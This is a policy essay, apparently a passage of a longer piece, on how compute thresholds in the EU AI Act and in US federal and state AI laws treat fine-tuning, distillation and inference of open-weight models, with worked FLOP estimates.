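# Compute thresholds and the fine-tuning, distillation and use of open AI models

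## How compute thresholds work and what the objection is

A compute threshold is an amount of computation set by law. If a developer uses more than that amount to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, extra duties apply to the model or its developer, such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents to a regulator. The European Union's AI Act sets such a threshold, as did a United States executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on entering office.

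The usual objection to compute thresholds is that they measure the wrong thing. Training a leading model from scratch costs a great deal, but adapting or running an existing one costs far less, and anybody can do either once a developer has released the model for download. A law based on training compute may therefore cover the largest laboratories but miss what other people do with the resulting models. How far the objection holds depends on how developers make a model and at which step the danger arises.

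### How developers make and release a language model

A language model is a network of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, which determine how the model behaves.

In pretraining, which comes first, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network. The network predicts each next fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with contributions from more than 100 experts. The result is called a base model, a term also used for any trained model that serves as the starting point for another.

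Fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small set of examples. A company might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, for instance. Developers use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, to turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, places the teaching of harmlessness in this second stage. The model therefore learns to refuse after much of the knowledge is already in its weights.

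Reasoning training also uses reinforcement learning. The model works through long problems in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answer, and learns to write out intermediate steps before answering. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot directly raise the best available capability, because the teacher must already exist, but it can spread that capability quickly, even when the teacher's weights are secret.

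Inference is running a trained model to produce answers. One answer takes far less computation than training did, although a service with hundreds of millions of users may over time use more computation for answers than its developer used for training. Users can also get better answers by using more computation at inference, either by letting a reasoning model work for longer or by asking the same question many times and keeping the best reply.

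Finally, a developer decides how to release the model. With a closed model, customers send requests to the company's computers, and the company can filter those requests or withdraw the service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run or retrain them on their own machines. The developer cannot recall the model, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can use it without anyone monitoring them.

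### What the law counts

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which engineers quote in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (2025), a law-journal article by Matteo Pistillo and colleagues, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled rather than its speed.

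*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, uses the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip that many developers used for AI training. It performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, and at that rate would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. The paper also estimates that renting chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million. *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), an article in the AI news publication Transformer, equates 10^27 FLOP with a standard laptop running for 30 million years. These figures can be scaled up or down to illustrate the three amounts that come up most often in the legal debate.

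| Training compute | A100 chips at full speed for one year | One laptop | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | about 10 | 3,000 years | about $70,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 1,000 | 300,000 years | about $7 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 10,000 | 3 million years | about $70 million |

Real chips never sustain their full speed, and the rental price is optimistic and covers only the final training run, not staff or failed experiments. Developing a model can therefore cost far more. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took roughly a fifth of 10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $14 million at these prices, but the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developing it cost "much more" than $100 million.

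The three thresholds also differ in how many models they cover. Only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 had when Pistillo and colleagues wrote. At the end of 2024, around 20 models appeared to be above 10^25, the threshold in the AI Act, and no known model was above 10^26, the general threshold in the American order. These counts are historical, and developers had been raising the compute of their largest runs about fourfold each year, so a fixed threshold covers more models over time.

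### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler first argue that training compute tracks capability. Researchers have found scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as its training compute grows. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. People also rely on it more widely, so its failures do more damage.

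Compute is thus linked to risk in three steps, from compute to loss, from loss to capability and from capability to risk. Heim and Koessler accept that every step is imprecise, and they call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Capability sometimes jumps as compute increases. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and performance rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well a society's institutions cope with attacks.

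Their remaining arguments are practical. A developer can calculate training compute from the model's design and the amount of data before training begins, so a regulator can ask for precautions in time. An ability test cannot be run until there is a model to test. Outsiders can also check the compute figure, at least in principle, because the companies that rent out chips know how many hours they have billed without needing to see the model's design or data. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the European, American and British arrangements all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

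Large models are expensive because of the compute they need, so a high threshold also spares startups and university groups and applies to firms that can afford to comply. This benefit shrinks as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every two years.

Heim and Koessler want the threshold to work only as an initial filter, and crossing it does not mean that a model is dangerous. The threshold picks out a small group of models for closer scrutiny, chiefly tests of what they can do, and the results should determine which safety measures the developer has to take. If the tests show that a large model is harmless, its developer should be free to drop the precautions. Heim and Koessler compare this with the American practice of checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before carrying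 out a full ecological risk assessment.

Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, objected to compute thresholds in 2024 when he vetoed a bill that contained one. He questioned whether the law should depend on the number of computations at all, rather than on an evaluation of a system's actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) replied that somebody still has to choose which systems to evaluate. Tests for dangerous capabilities are slow and expensive, and requiring them for every new model would ruin many startups for little gain in safety.

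I think the filter argument deals better with one kind of error than with the other.

A harmless model above the threshold undergoes some testing and is then exempt from further requirements, but a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches this second stage. Small specialised models are the obvious example. When researchers set MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules, to find the most toxic compounds instead of the least, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including some known chemical agents. Heim and Koessler leave such systems to other rules.

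They also recommend counting only pretraining compute, not fine-tuning. They argue that scaling laws relate performance to pretraining compute, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total (14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model). Counting fine-tuning would also mean measuring again each time anyone adapted a model. They grant that work after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but they did not expect it to let a model skip several generations.

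That expectation looks less secure than it did in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra compute when models are used. In November 2026 OpenAI published a chart of how well its models predict text after pretraining alone. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, are at nearly the same level on the chart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. By contrast, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, stresses in the accompanying article, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, that pretraining creates latent capabilities, which prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then draw out. The two accounts are compatible,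 and if both are right, pretraining is a good guide to what a model could become but a weaker guide to what it can do at a given time.

### Three claims inside one objection

Critics tend to present the objection as a single point, but it contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

**A downstream modifier can cheaply make a model more dangerous.** A downstream modifier is a person or company that changes a model somebody else trained. They can strip out the model's refusals, so that it gives help it was already able to give, or teach it a skill it lacked. The first is more plausible. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, report that fine-tuning can considerably change performance on narrow tasks but in most cases does not significantly raise general capability. However, a narrow skill may be all that a malicious user wants.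 *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that cheaper and more accessible models make the problem worse, because more people can then modify them.

**A developer that would have crossed the threshold can reach high capability while staying below it.** Pistillo and Villalobos describe several methods: heavy fine-tuning of a smaller model, distillation and related kinds of reuse, enlarging an existing model instead of starting afresh, and using more compute for inference. They estimate that reuse can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten, and that raising inference compute 100- to 1,000-fold above the usual optimum can cut it by a factor of about 100. They warn that the estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings.

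This can happen even if no developer is trying to evade the law. Algorithmic efficiency improves over time, so a given capability requires less and less training compute. Pistillo and colleagues cite research that equates the improvement with a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 in about two and a half years. Heim and Koessler call this natural progress and distinguish it from circumvention. The distinction matters for deciding whether a company has behaved badly, but it doesn't change how dangerous a model below the threshold is.

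**A user can run public weights with no training at all.** Downloading a model and asking it questions adds nothing to any count of training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing regimes and finds that all of them attach duties to training and none to inference. Hardware is also becoming less of a barrier. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points to the Qwen3.5 family of February 2026, which circulated in small and compressed versions that people could run locally. Unlike the other two claims, however, this one is limited because a user who trains nothing depends on capabilities already in the weights, even if extra inference compute draws more out of them.

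### Two meanings of "target dangerous AI"

Whether these claims defeat compute thresholds depends on what the thresholds are for. To "target dangerous AI" may mean finding a dangerous base model before its developer releases it, or controlling what people do with a model after release. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds for the first purpose, and much of the objection concerns the second.

The claim about developers below the threshold directly challenges the threshold's first job, because a model that never reaches the threshold may be released untested. The claim about users running public weights challenges that job only if the model was below the threshold when it was released. If the model was above it, the developer had duties before release, and any failure lies in what those duties required or how well the developer carried them out.

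Measuring a model's original training compute cannot stop someone from downloading its weights and retraining them. But Heim and Koessler say that a thorough evaluation should include fine-tuning and other enhancements, to bring out as much of the model's capability as possible. If a few days of retraining would make a model dangerous, the developer can try that retraining before release. If the evaluation of a closed model misses a danger, the developer can partly correct the mistake by adding filters or withdrawing access, but after releasing a model's weights, it no longer controls every copy.

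## What the laws count and whom they leave out

A law's definition of "developer" or "provider" and its list of computations that count toward the compute total matter as much as the number of FLOP it sets as a threshold, which gets most of the attention. Together they determine whether anyone has to test a model before its weights become public, or answer for a changed copy afterwards. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have laws with a compute threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order also contained one, as did a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

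### The European Union's two lines

The AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A provider is any person or organisation that develops such a model, or has somebody else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name in the course of a commercial activity. Uploading a model to a public repository for free counts as placing it on the market, and the provider is then the developer, not the company that hosts the repository.

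These examples come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the Act and intends to enforce it. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act sets no compute threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose, but the guidelines add an indicative one. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP is still too narrow to qualify, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP may qualify.

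For many language models, the provider can estimate training compute as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) and D is the number of tokens, or text fragments, in training. One of the Commission's examples has 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP and puts it above the threshold. Another is larger, with 3.8 billion parameters, but falls below the threshold because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

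Most duties at this level concern documents: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classes it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The provider must also estimate the compute before the main pretraining run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof, and the Commission does not accept safeguards, such as filters, as a reason.

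Compute only creates a presumption, so a model below the 10^25 threshold can also be placed in the systemic-risk class. The Commission can designate one on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Paul, Weiss's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a law-firm summary, lists the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the training compute and the kinds of input and output among these criteria. The annex also includes benchmark results and the number of registered users. Designation is how a very capable model trained with little compute, such as a good distilled one, could enter the class.

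However, only compute figures currently trigger the duty to notify, so the provider of a capable model below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission. If the Commission designates the model under Annex XIII, the provider's additional duties begin when it learns of the decision, and by then the weights may have been public for months.

The Commission can adjust the 10^25 figure, or add benchmarks to it, through secondary legislation.

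### What goes into the European total

The Act counts training compute cumulatively. One of its recitals lists pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, so the European count is broader than the pretraining-only count that Heim and Koessler recommended. Under the guidelines, a provider should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities and estimate the total to within 30%. The provider can leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

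A provider that distills a model by training a student on a teacher's outputs must count the compute used to generate those outputs if it keeps them private. If it generates 100 answers and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute used for all 100. It does not have to count the compute used to train the teacher or to generate synthetic data that anyone can access. A company could therefore train a student on a public collection of a leading model's answers and report little more than the compute for the student's own training run.

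The law probably treats a laboratory's distillation of its own model differently. The European Commission considers everything a provider does to a model after the main pretraining run part of the same model's lifecycle, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. On that reading, a small model that a laboratory distils from its own systemic-risk model keeps the classification, while a competitor's model trained on the larger model's outputs does not inherit it.

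### The exemption for open-source models

The AI Act's open-source exemption is quite small, though critics sometimes treat it as a gap that could let dangerous models through. Exempt providers need not keep technical documentation for the authorities or supply documentation to companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. All of them must still have a copyright policy and a training-data summary.

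To qualify, a provider must also release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it without paying, although the licence may contain proportionate safety restrictions. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires a further agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. An open-weight model is therefore not necessarily open-source under the Act.

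The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The provider of an open-weight model above 10^25 FLOP has the same duties as the provider of a closed one. A dangerous open model falls outside the Act's safety duties only if its training compute was below that threshold and the Commission did not designate it, or if somebody changed it after release.

### The one-third rule

The AI Act does not specify when a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the changed model. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original model did.

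For an original model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means 10^25 FLOP of further training. The Commission chose a relative figure because training a large model on the same amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one.

Modifiers often cannot find out how much compute the original developer used. If they cannot estimate it either, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. This fallback can be much stricter than the rule it replaces. If the original run took 10^26 FLOP, a modifier who knows this becomes a provider at about 3.3 × 10^25, but one who cannot know or estimate it becomes a provider at a tenth of that. A developer's secrecy can therefore subject the people who adapt its model to a stricter rule, without affecting the developer.

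The duties of a modifier who counts as a provider depend on the original model. If that model had no systemic risk, the modifier must document only the modification and its data. If the original had systemic risk, the changed model is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the safety duties.

The European Commission expects few modifications to reach the one-third threshold at present and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* tells companies that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass one third. This is hard to reconcile with the principle in the guidelines, which covers significant changes in systemic risk, among others. Someone who removes the refusals from a systemic-risk model with a trivial amount of compute might well cause such a change. The guidelines still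 allow that person to be called a provider, since the threshold is only indicative and the Commission promises to assess cases individually. But a company that reads the FAQ would conclude that it has nothing to do.

The guidelines also compare one modification with one original model and have no rule for a chain of companies that each add a quarter more compute. Another gap lies between the two European thresholds. Suppose an original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the systemic-risk line of 10^25. A modifier who adds 4 × 10^24 has passed one third of the original compute and becomes a provider. Because the guidelines also count the compute behind any existing weights that go into a model, the total of 1.3 × 10^25 appears to trigger the presumption of systemic risk. A modifier who adds 2 × 10^24 also ends up with a model above 10^25 but has not passed one third, so nobody has the safety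 duties under the compute tests.

The Commission chose one third because, it argues, a provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification of that size would alter the systemic risk, so the duty should pass to the modifier. This implies that the original provider should be able to foresee the effects of smaller modifications and include them in its own risk assessment, though the Commission does not state this as a duty. For open weights, this implication may be the most useful part of the guidelines, because it places responsibility for fine-tuning that uses little compute on the company that decides whether to release the model.

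### Two American texts that are no longer live

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected model weights, and their safety test results. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 FLOP for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins. These were interim figures that the Secretary of Commerce could replace. The order had no separate threshold for fine-tuning and no clause on distillation or inference.

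The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, in an attempt to cover small specialised models that a general threshold misses. It would not have covered the drug-design tool MegaSyn, which worked with small molecules rather than biological sequences. The state laws have no equivalent. They apply only to foundation models, which must have a broad training set and a general purpose, so they exclude narrow biological models regardless of how much compute was used to train them.

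California's SB 1047 would have gone further than the order. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an early version would have required developers of especially advanced systems to conduct risk assessments under the supervision of a new state body. The version that reached Newsom covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

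SB 1047, the Californian bill, set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning. For an original model at exactly 10^26 FLOP, that was close to the European threshold, which is one third of the original model's compute. The gap widens for larger models because the European threshold rises with the original model's compute. A company fine-tuning a model of 6 × 10^26 FLOP would reach the SB 1047 threshold at 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the European threshold at 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

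SB 1047 also covered fine-tuning below its compute threshold. It would have required the original developer to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives, including copies that other people had lightly fine-tuned, from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have made releasing the weights a much more serious legal decision. The state laws that followed do not impose this duty.

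### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The text does not mention distillation or the computation used to produce synthetic data, so a student model's total may be smaller in California than in Europe.

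The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act the same definition, almost word for word. The engrossed text of Illinois's SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, does too, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the compute count in the enacted law in the same terms. A developer's own reasoning training therefore counts in all three states. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, points out that including this training can push a model over the threshold even if pretraining alone does not. For example, a laboratory that uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has a frontier model.

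It is less clear how the laws treat fine-tuning by someone other than the original developer. In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the definition. The natural reading is that the person's own compute must exceed 10^26 FLOP. On that reading, a company that downloads a model trained with that much compute and fine-tunes it for a week is not a frontier developer. If the company instead downloads a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^25, the result may well be a frontier model, but neither the company nor the original developer has used enough compute to be its frontier developer.

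The engrossed Illinois text lacks the phrase about the computing power the person has used. It refers to anyone who trains a frontier model using computing power that meets the definition, and that definition counts the original training run. A court could read this as covering someone who fine-tunes another company's model, though the reference to modifications by "the developer" suggests otherwise. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the New York law applies to them, which is sensible even though it probably does not.

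The original version of New York's law is also the only one of these texts to name distillation. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that a model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model itself if the compute used to produce it cost more than $5 million. At the rental price from Heim and Koessler, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a fourteenth of the general threshold. The amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed the clause.

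Removing the clause changed less than it seems, because the original duties applied only to developers who had already spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. The clause would have covered a large laboratory's distilled models but not those of a startup that copied a large laboratory. For open weights, the more important loss is the ban on deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the amendments also removed. New York could have invoked that ban before a release. The remaining duty is to publish and report.

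All three states reserve their heavier duties for large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and summarise the results when they deploy a model. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident, such as one involving expert-level help with a biological weapon, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties, but they must publish basic facts about the model, report critical safety incidents and refrain from misleading statements about risk. California also forbids every frontier developer to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law, and requires it to tell those staff about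 their rights. The civil penalties in SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers.

Releasing weights counts as deployment under these laws, because they define deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy. So a large developer must publish its risk summary before or when it releases the weights. The framework's cybersecurity section, however, covers only unreleased weights.

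New York's law exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state that do academic research. Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires an annual independent audit. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many of its duties starting in 2028.

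California's legislature acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need additional legislation. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. The department can only recommend changes, whereas the European Commission can change its compute threshold itself.

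### Three actors under each rule

The table applies the rules to a model that is already public and whose original training passed the relevant threshold. It covers only duties that depend on compute thresholds. Criminal law still applies to anyone who uses a model to commit a crime.

| Rule and status | Company that fine-tunes the model | Company that distils it into a student | Person who runs it unchanged |
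|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with the 2025 guidelines (in application) | Becomes a provider above about one third of the original compute | Provider if the student is general-purpose; safety duties above 10^25 FLOP or after designation | No provider duties |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | No separate fine-tuning line | Reports only if the student passes 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological sequences | No duties |
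| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Covered from 3 × 10^25 FLOP if the cost exceeds $10 million | Covered only if the student passes 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | No duties |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Probably outside unless its own training passes 10^26 FLOP | Outside unless the student passes 10^26 FLOP | No duties |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | As in California; the distillation clause is gone | No duties |
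| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Probably outside, but the wording is less clear | Outside unless the student passes 10^26 FLOP | No duties |

The entries for distillation assume that the company trains the student from scratch. Many companies would instead fine-tune a small public model on the teacher's answers. In the EU, such a company counts as a modifier of the small model, and the one-third rule applies to that model's compute, however capable the teacher was.

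The last column has an exception in the EU. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the model's provider, even if it has not changed the weights. This is the only case in any of these texts where using a model without training it brings a model provider's duties. The rule does not affect someone who runs the model privately.

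### Duties on paper and in practice

Statutes set out duties and penalties, but there is little evidence so far on whether developers count their compute honestly or whether a published framework makes any model safer. According to the guidelines, the European Commission can impose fines from 2 August 2026 of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. From the same date it can demand information, evaluate models itself and order a provider to recall a model from the market, although a recall would not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

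The American penalties are smaller. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Renting the chips for a training run at the 10^26 threshold costs about $70 million, so such a fine may matter less to a large developer than the publicity that comes with it.

The scope of California's SB 53 is not fully settled. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Scott Singer and twelve co-authors list which companies such policies should cover among the choices California still faces in implementation. They describe the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, by trusting companies to disclose their practices and giving public bodies the means to check. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly groups the three state laws around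 transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes this quickly.

California's first public summary of critical safety incidents is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. They will be of limited use for judging the objection to compute thresholds, because the laws define a critical safety incident as one that involves a frontier model. California and Illinois encourage frontier developers to report incidents with smaller models but do not require it. If a student model of 10^24 FLOP helped someone carry out an attack, these laws would not require its developer to tell any of the three states.

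## Calculating the compute needed to adapt and run a model

A language model's size and the amount of text it processes are enough to estimate the FLOP it uses. By these estimates, ordinary fine-tuning and everyday use fall far below every threshold in the laws. The estimates also help to distinguish ways around a threshold that depend on an existing model that took a lot of compute to train from ways that a developer could use without one.

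### Two formulas

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. It multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a sum, so running a model with P parameters takes about 2 × P FLOP per token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, estimated training compute from this count.

Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running the model. After the model makes its prediction, the training algorithm works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about 4 × P operations, according to *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025). Adding the 2 × P for the prediction gives 6 × P per token, or 6 × P × D for D tokens, which is the formula in the European guidelines.

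Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and releases the weights. A company then fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens, about as much text as several hundred novels, and uses the fine-tuned model to generate a million tokens.

| Task | Tokens | Calculation | FLOP | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6 × P × D | 6.3 × 10^24 | all |
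| Fine-tuning | 100 million | 6 × P × D | 4.2 × 10^19 | 1/150,000 |
| Generating text | 1 million | 2 × P × tokens | 1.4 × 10^17 | 1/45,000,000 |

At the rental price from Heim and Koessler, the original training costs about $4.4 million and the fine-tuning about $30. The original model's training compute is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so its developer would have only the lighter duties unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk.

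The company would have to use 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, 50,000 times as much as it did, to reach the EU's one-third line for modifiers. P is the same in both runs, so it cancels out and the comparison depends only on the amount of text. For this model, the line is at 5 trillion tokens. The fallback figure for modifiers who cannot estimate the original compute is lower, at 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but still about 800 times the company's total.

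### How accurate the formulas are

The Swiss open model described in *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) closely matches the example, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Its reported training compute is 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, 7% above the simple formula's result.

In their successor project, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the 70-billion-parameter model processed about 430 to 710 tokens per second on each chip during the main stages of training. At those speeds, fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would take about 40 to 65 chip-hours. A machine with eight such chips could finish in about five to eight hours if it were equally efficient.

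A regulator who does not know the size of the model or its training data can estimate the compute from the hardware. The European Commission's method is to multiply the number of chips by the time in use, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they reached. The last figure is the difficult one, and the Commission's own examples assume 50%. Training Apertus took about 6 million chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50%, this comes to about 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put the model above the systemic-risk threshold. *Apertus 1.5* reports that the 70-billion-parameter model reached at most one third of peak speed, which would lower the estimate to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator can therefore use rental records to detect a grossly false report, but cannot tell which side of a threshold a model near it falls on without also knowing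 how efficiently the chips ran.

The formulas need adjusting for some models and some kinds of training. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of its network, so P should be the number of parameters active for each token. *ÜberWeb* (2026) calculates training compute this way. A mixture-of-experts model with 700 billion parameters, of which 70 billion are active, takes about as much compute per token as the dense model in the example. The Commission's version of the formula is for dense models and defines P as the total number of parameters, so applying it to this mixture-of-experts model would overstate the training compute tenfold.

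Long inputs also increase the compute needed, because the model compares each token with the ones before it. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives a formula for this increase. For a model with the dimensions of Apertus, the increase is about 4% at 4,000 tokens of context and about 60% at 65,000. Developers usually use very long inputs in only a small part of training, so their total compute changes little, but a user who submits long documents needs the extra compute every time.

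Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token than ordinary fine-tuning because the model must generate the text it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate the attempts, another to compare them with a reference model, and then the usual training step, for a total of 10 × P per token instead of 6 × P. If the 70-billion-parameter model makes eight attempts at each of 100,000 problems, at 5,000 tokens per attempt, the total is 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP. This is nearly 70 times the compute of the company's fine-tuning run but less than a two-thousandth of that used in the original training.

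### A threshold low enough to catch fine-tuning

A law would need a threshold of about 4 × 10^19 FLOP to cover the company's fine-tuning run, about 2,400 times lower than the EU's threshold of 10^23 for general-purpose models. More than 200 models had already passed the EU's threshold, and the research institute Epoch AI had identified another 126 that might have, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

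A threshold of 4 × 10^19 would cover a lot of ordinary research and business. Training a small model of 600 million parameters from scratch on 12 billion tokens would cross it. So would fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 900 million tokens of a company's own documents. One A100 chip running at full speed would reach it in 37 hours. If the law also counted inference, a customer-service assistant built on the 70-billion-parameter model would cross the threshold after 300,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each.

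Regulators would have to find these projects before they could supervise them. At the end of 2024, the public repository Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that fine-tuning is too widespread for regulators to track, and note that in some cases it costs less than 0.01% as much as pretraining.

Such a low threshold would also be easy to avoid. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP, almost 90 times less than the proposed threshold. A relative threshold would also have to be very low. To cover the company's run, it would have to be set at 1/150,000, and hardly any adaptation of a model would stay below that.

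### Which methods need an expensive model first

Pistillo and Villalobos describe four ways to stay below a compute threshold: fine-tuning, model reuse, model expansion and extra inference. These methods differ in how much they depend on an existing trained model, and therefore in how much a regulator can achieve by examining large models before release.

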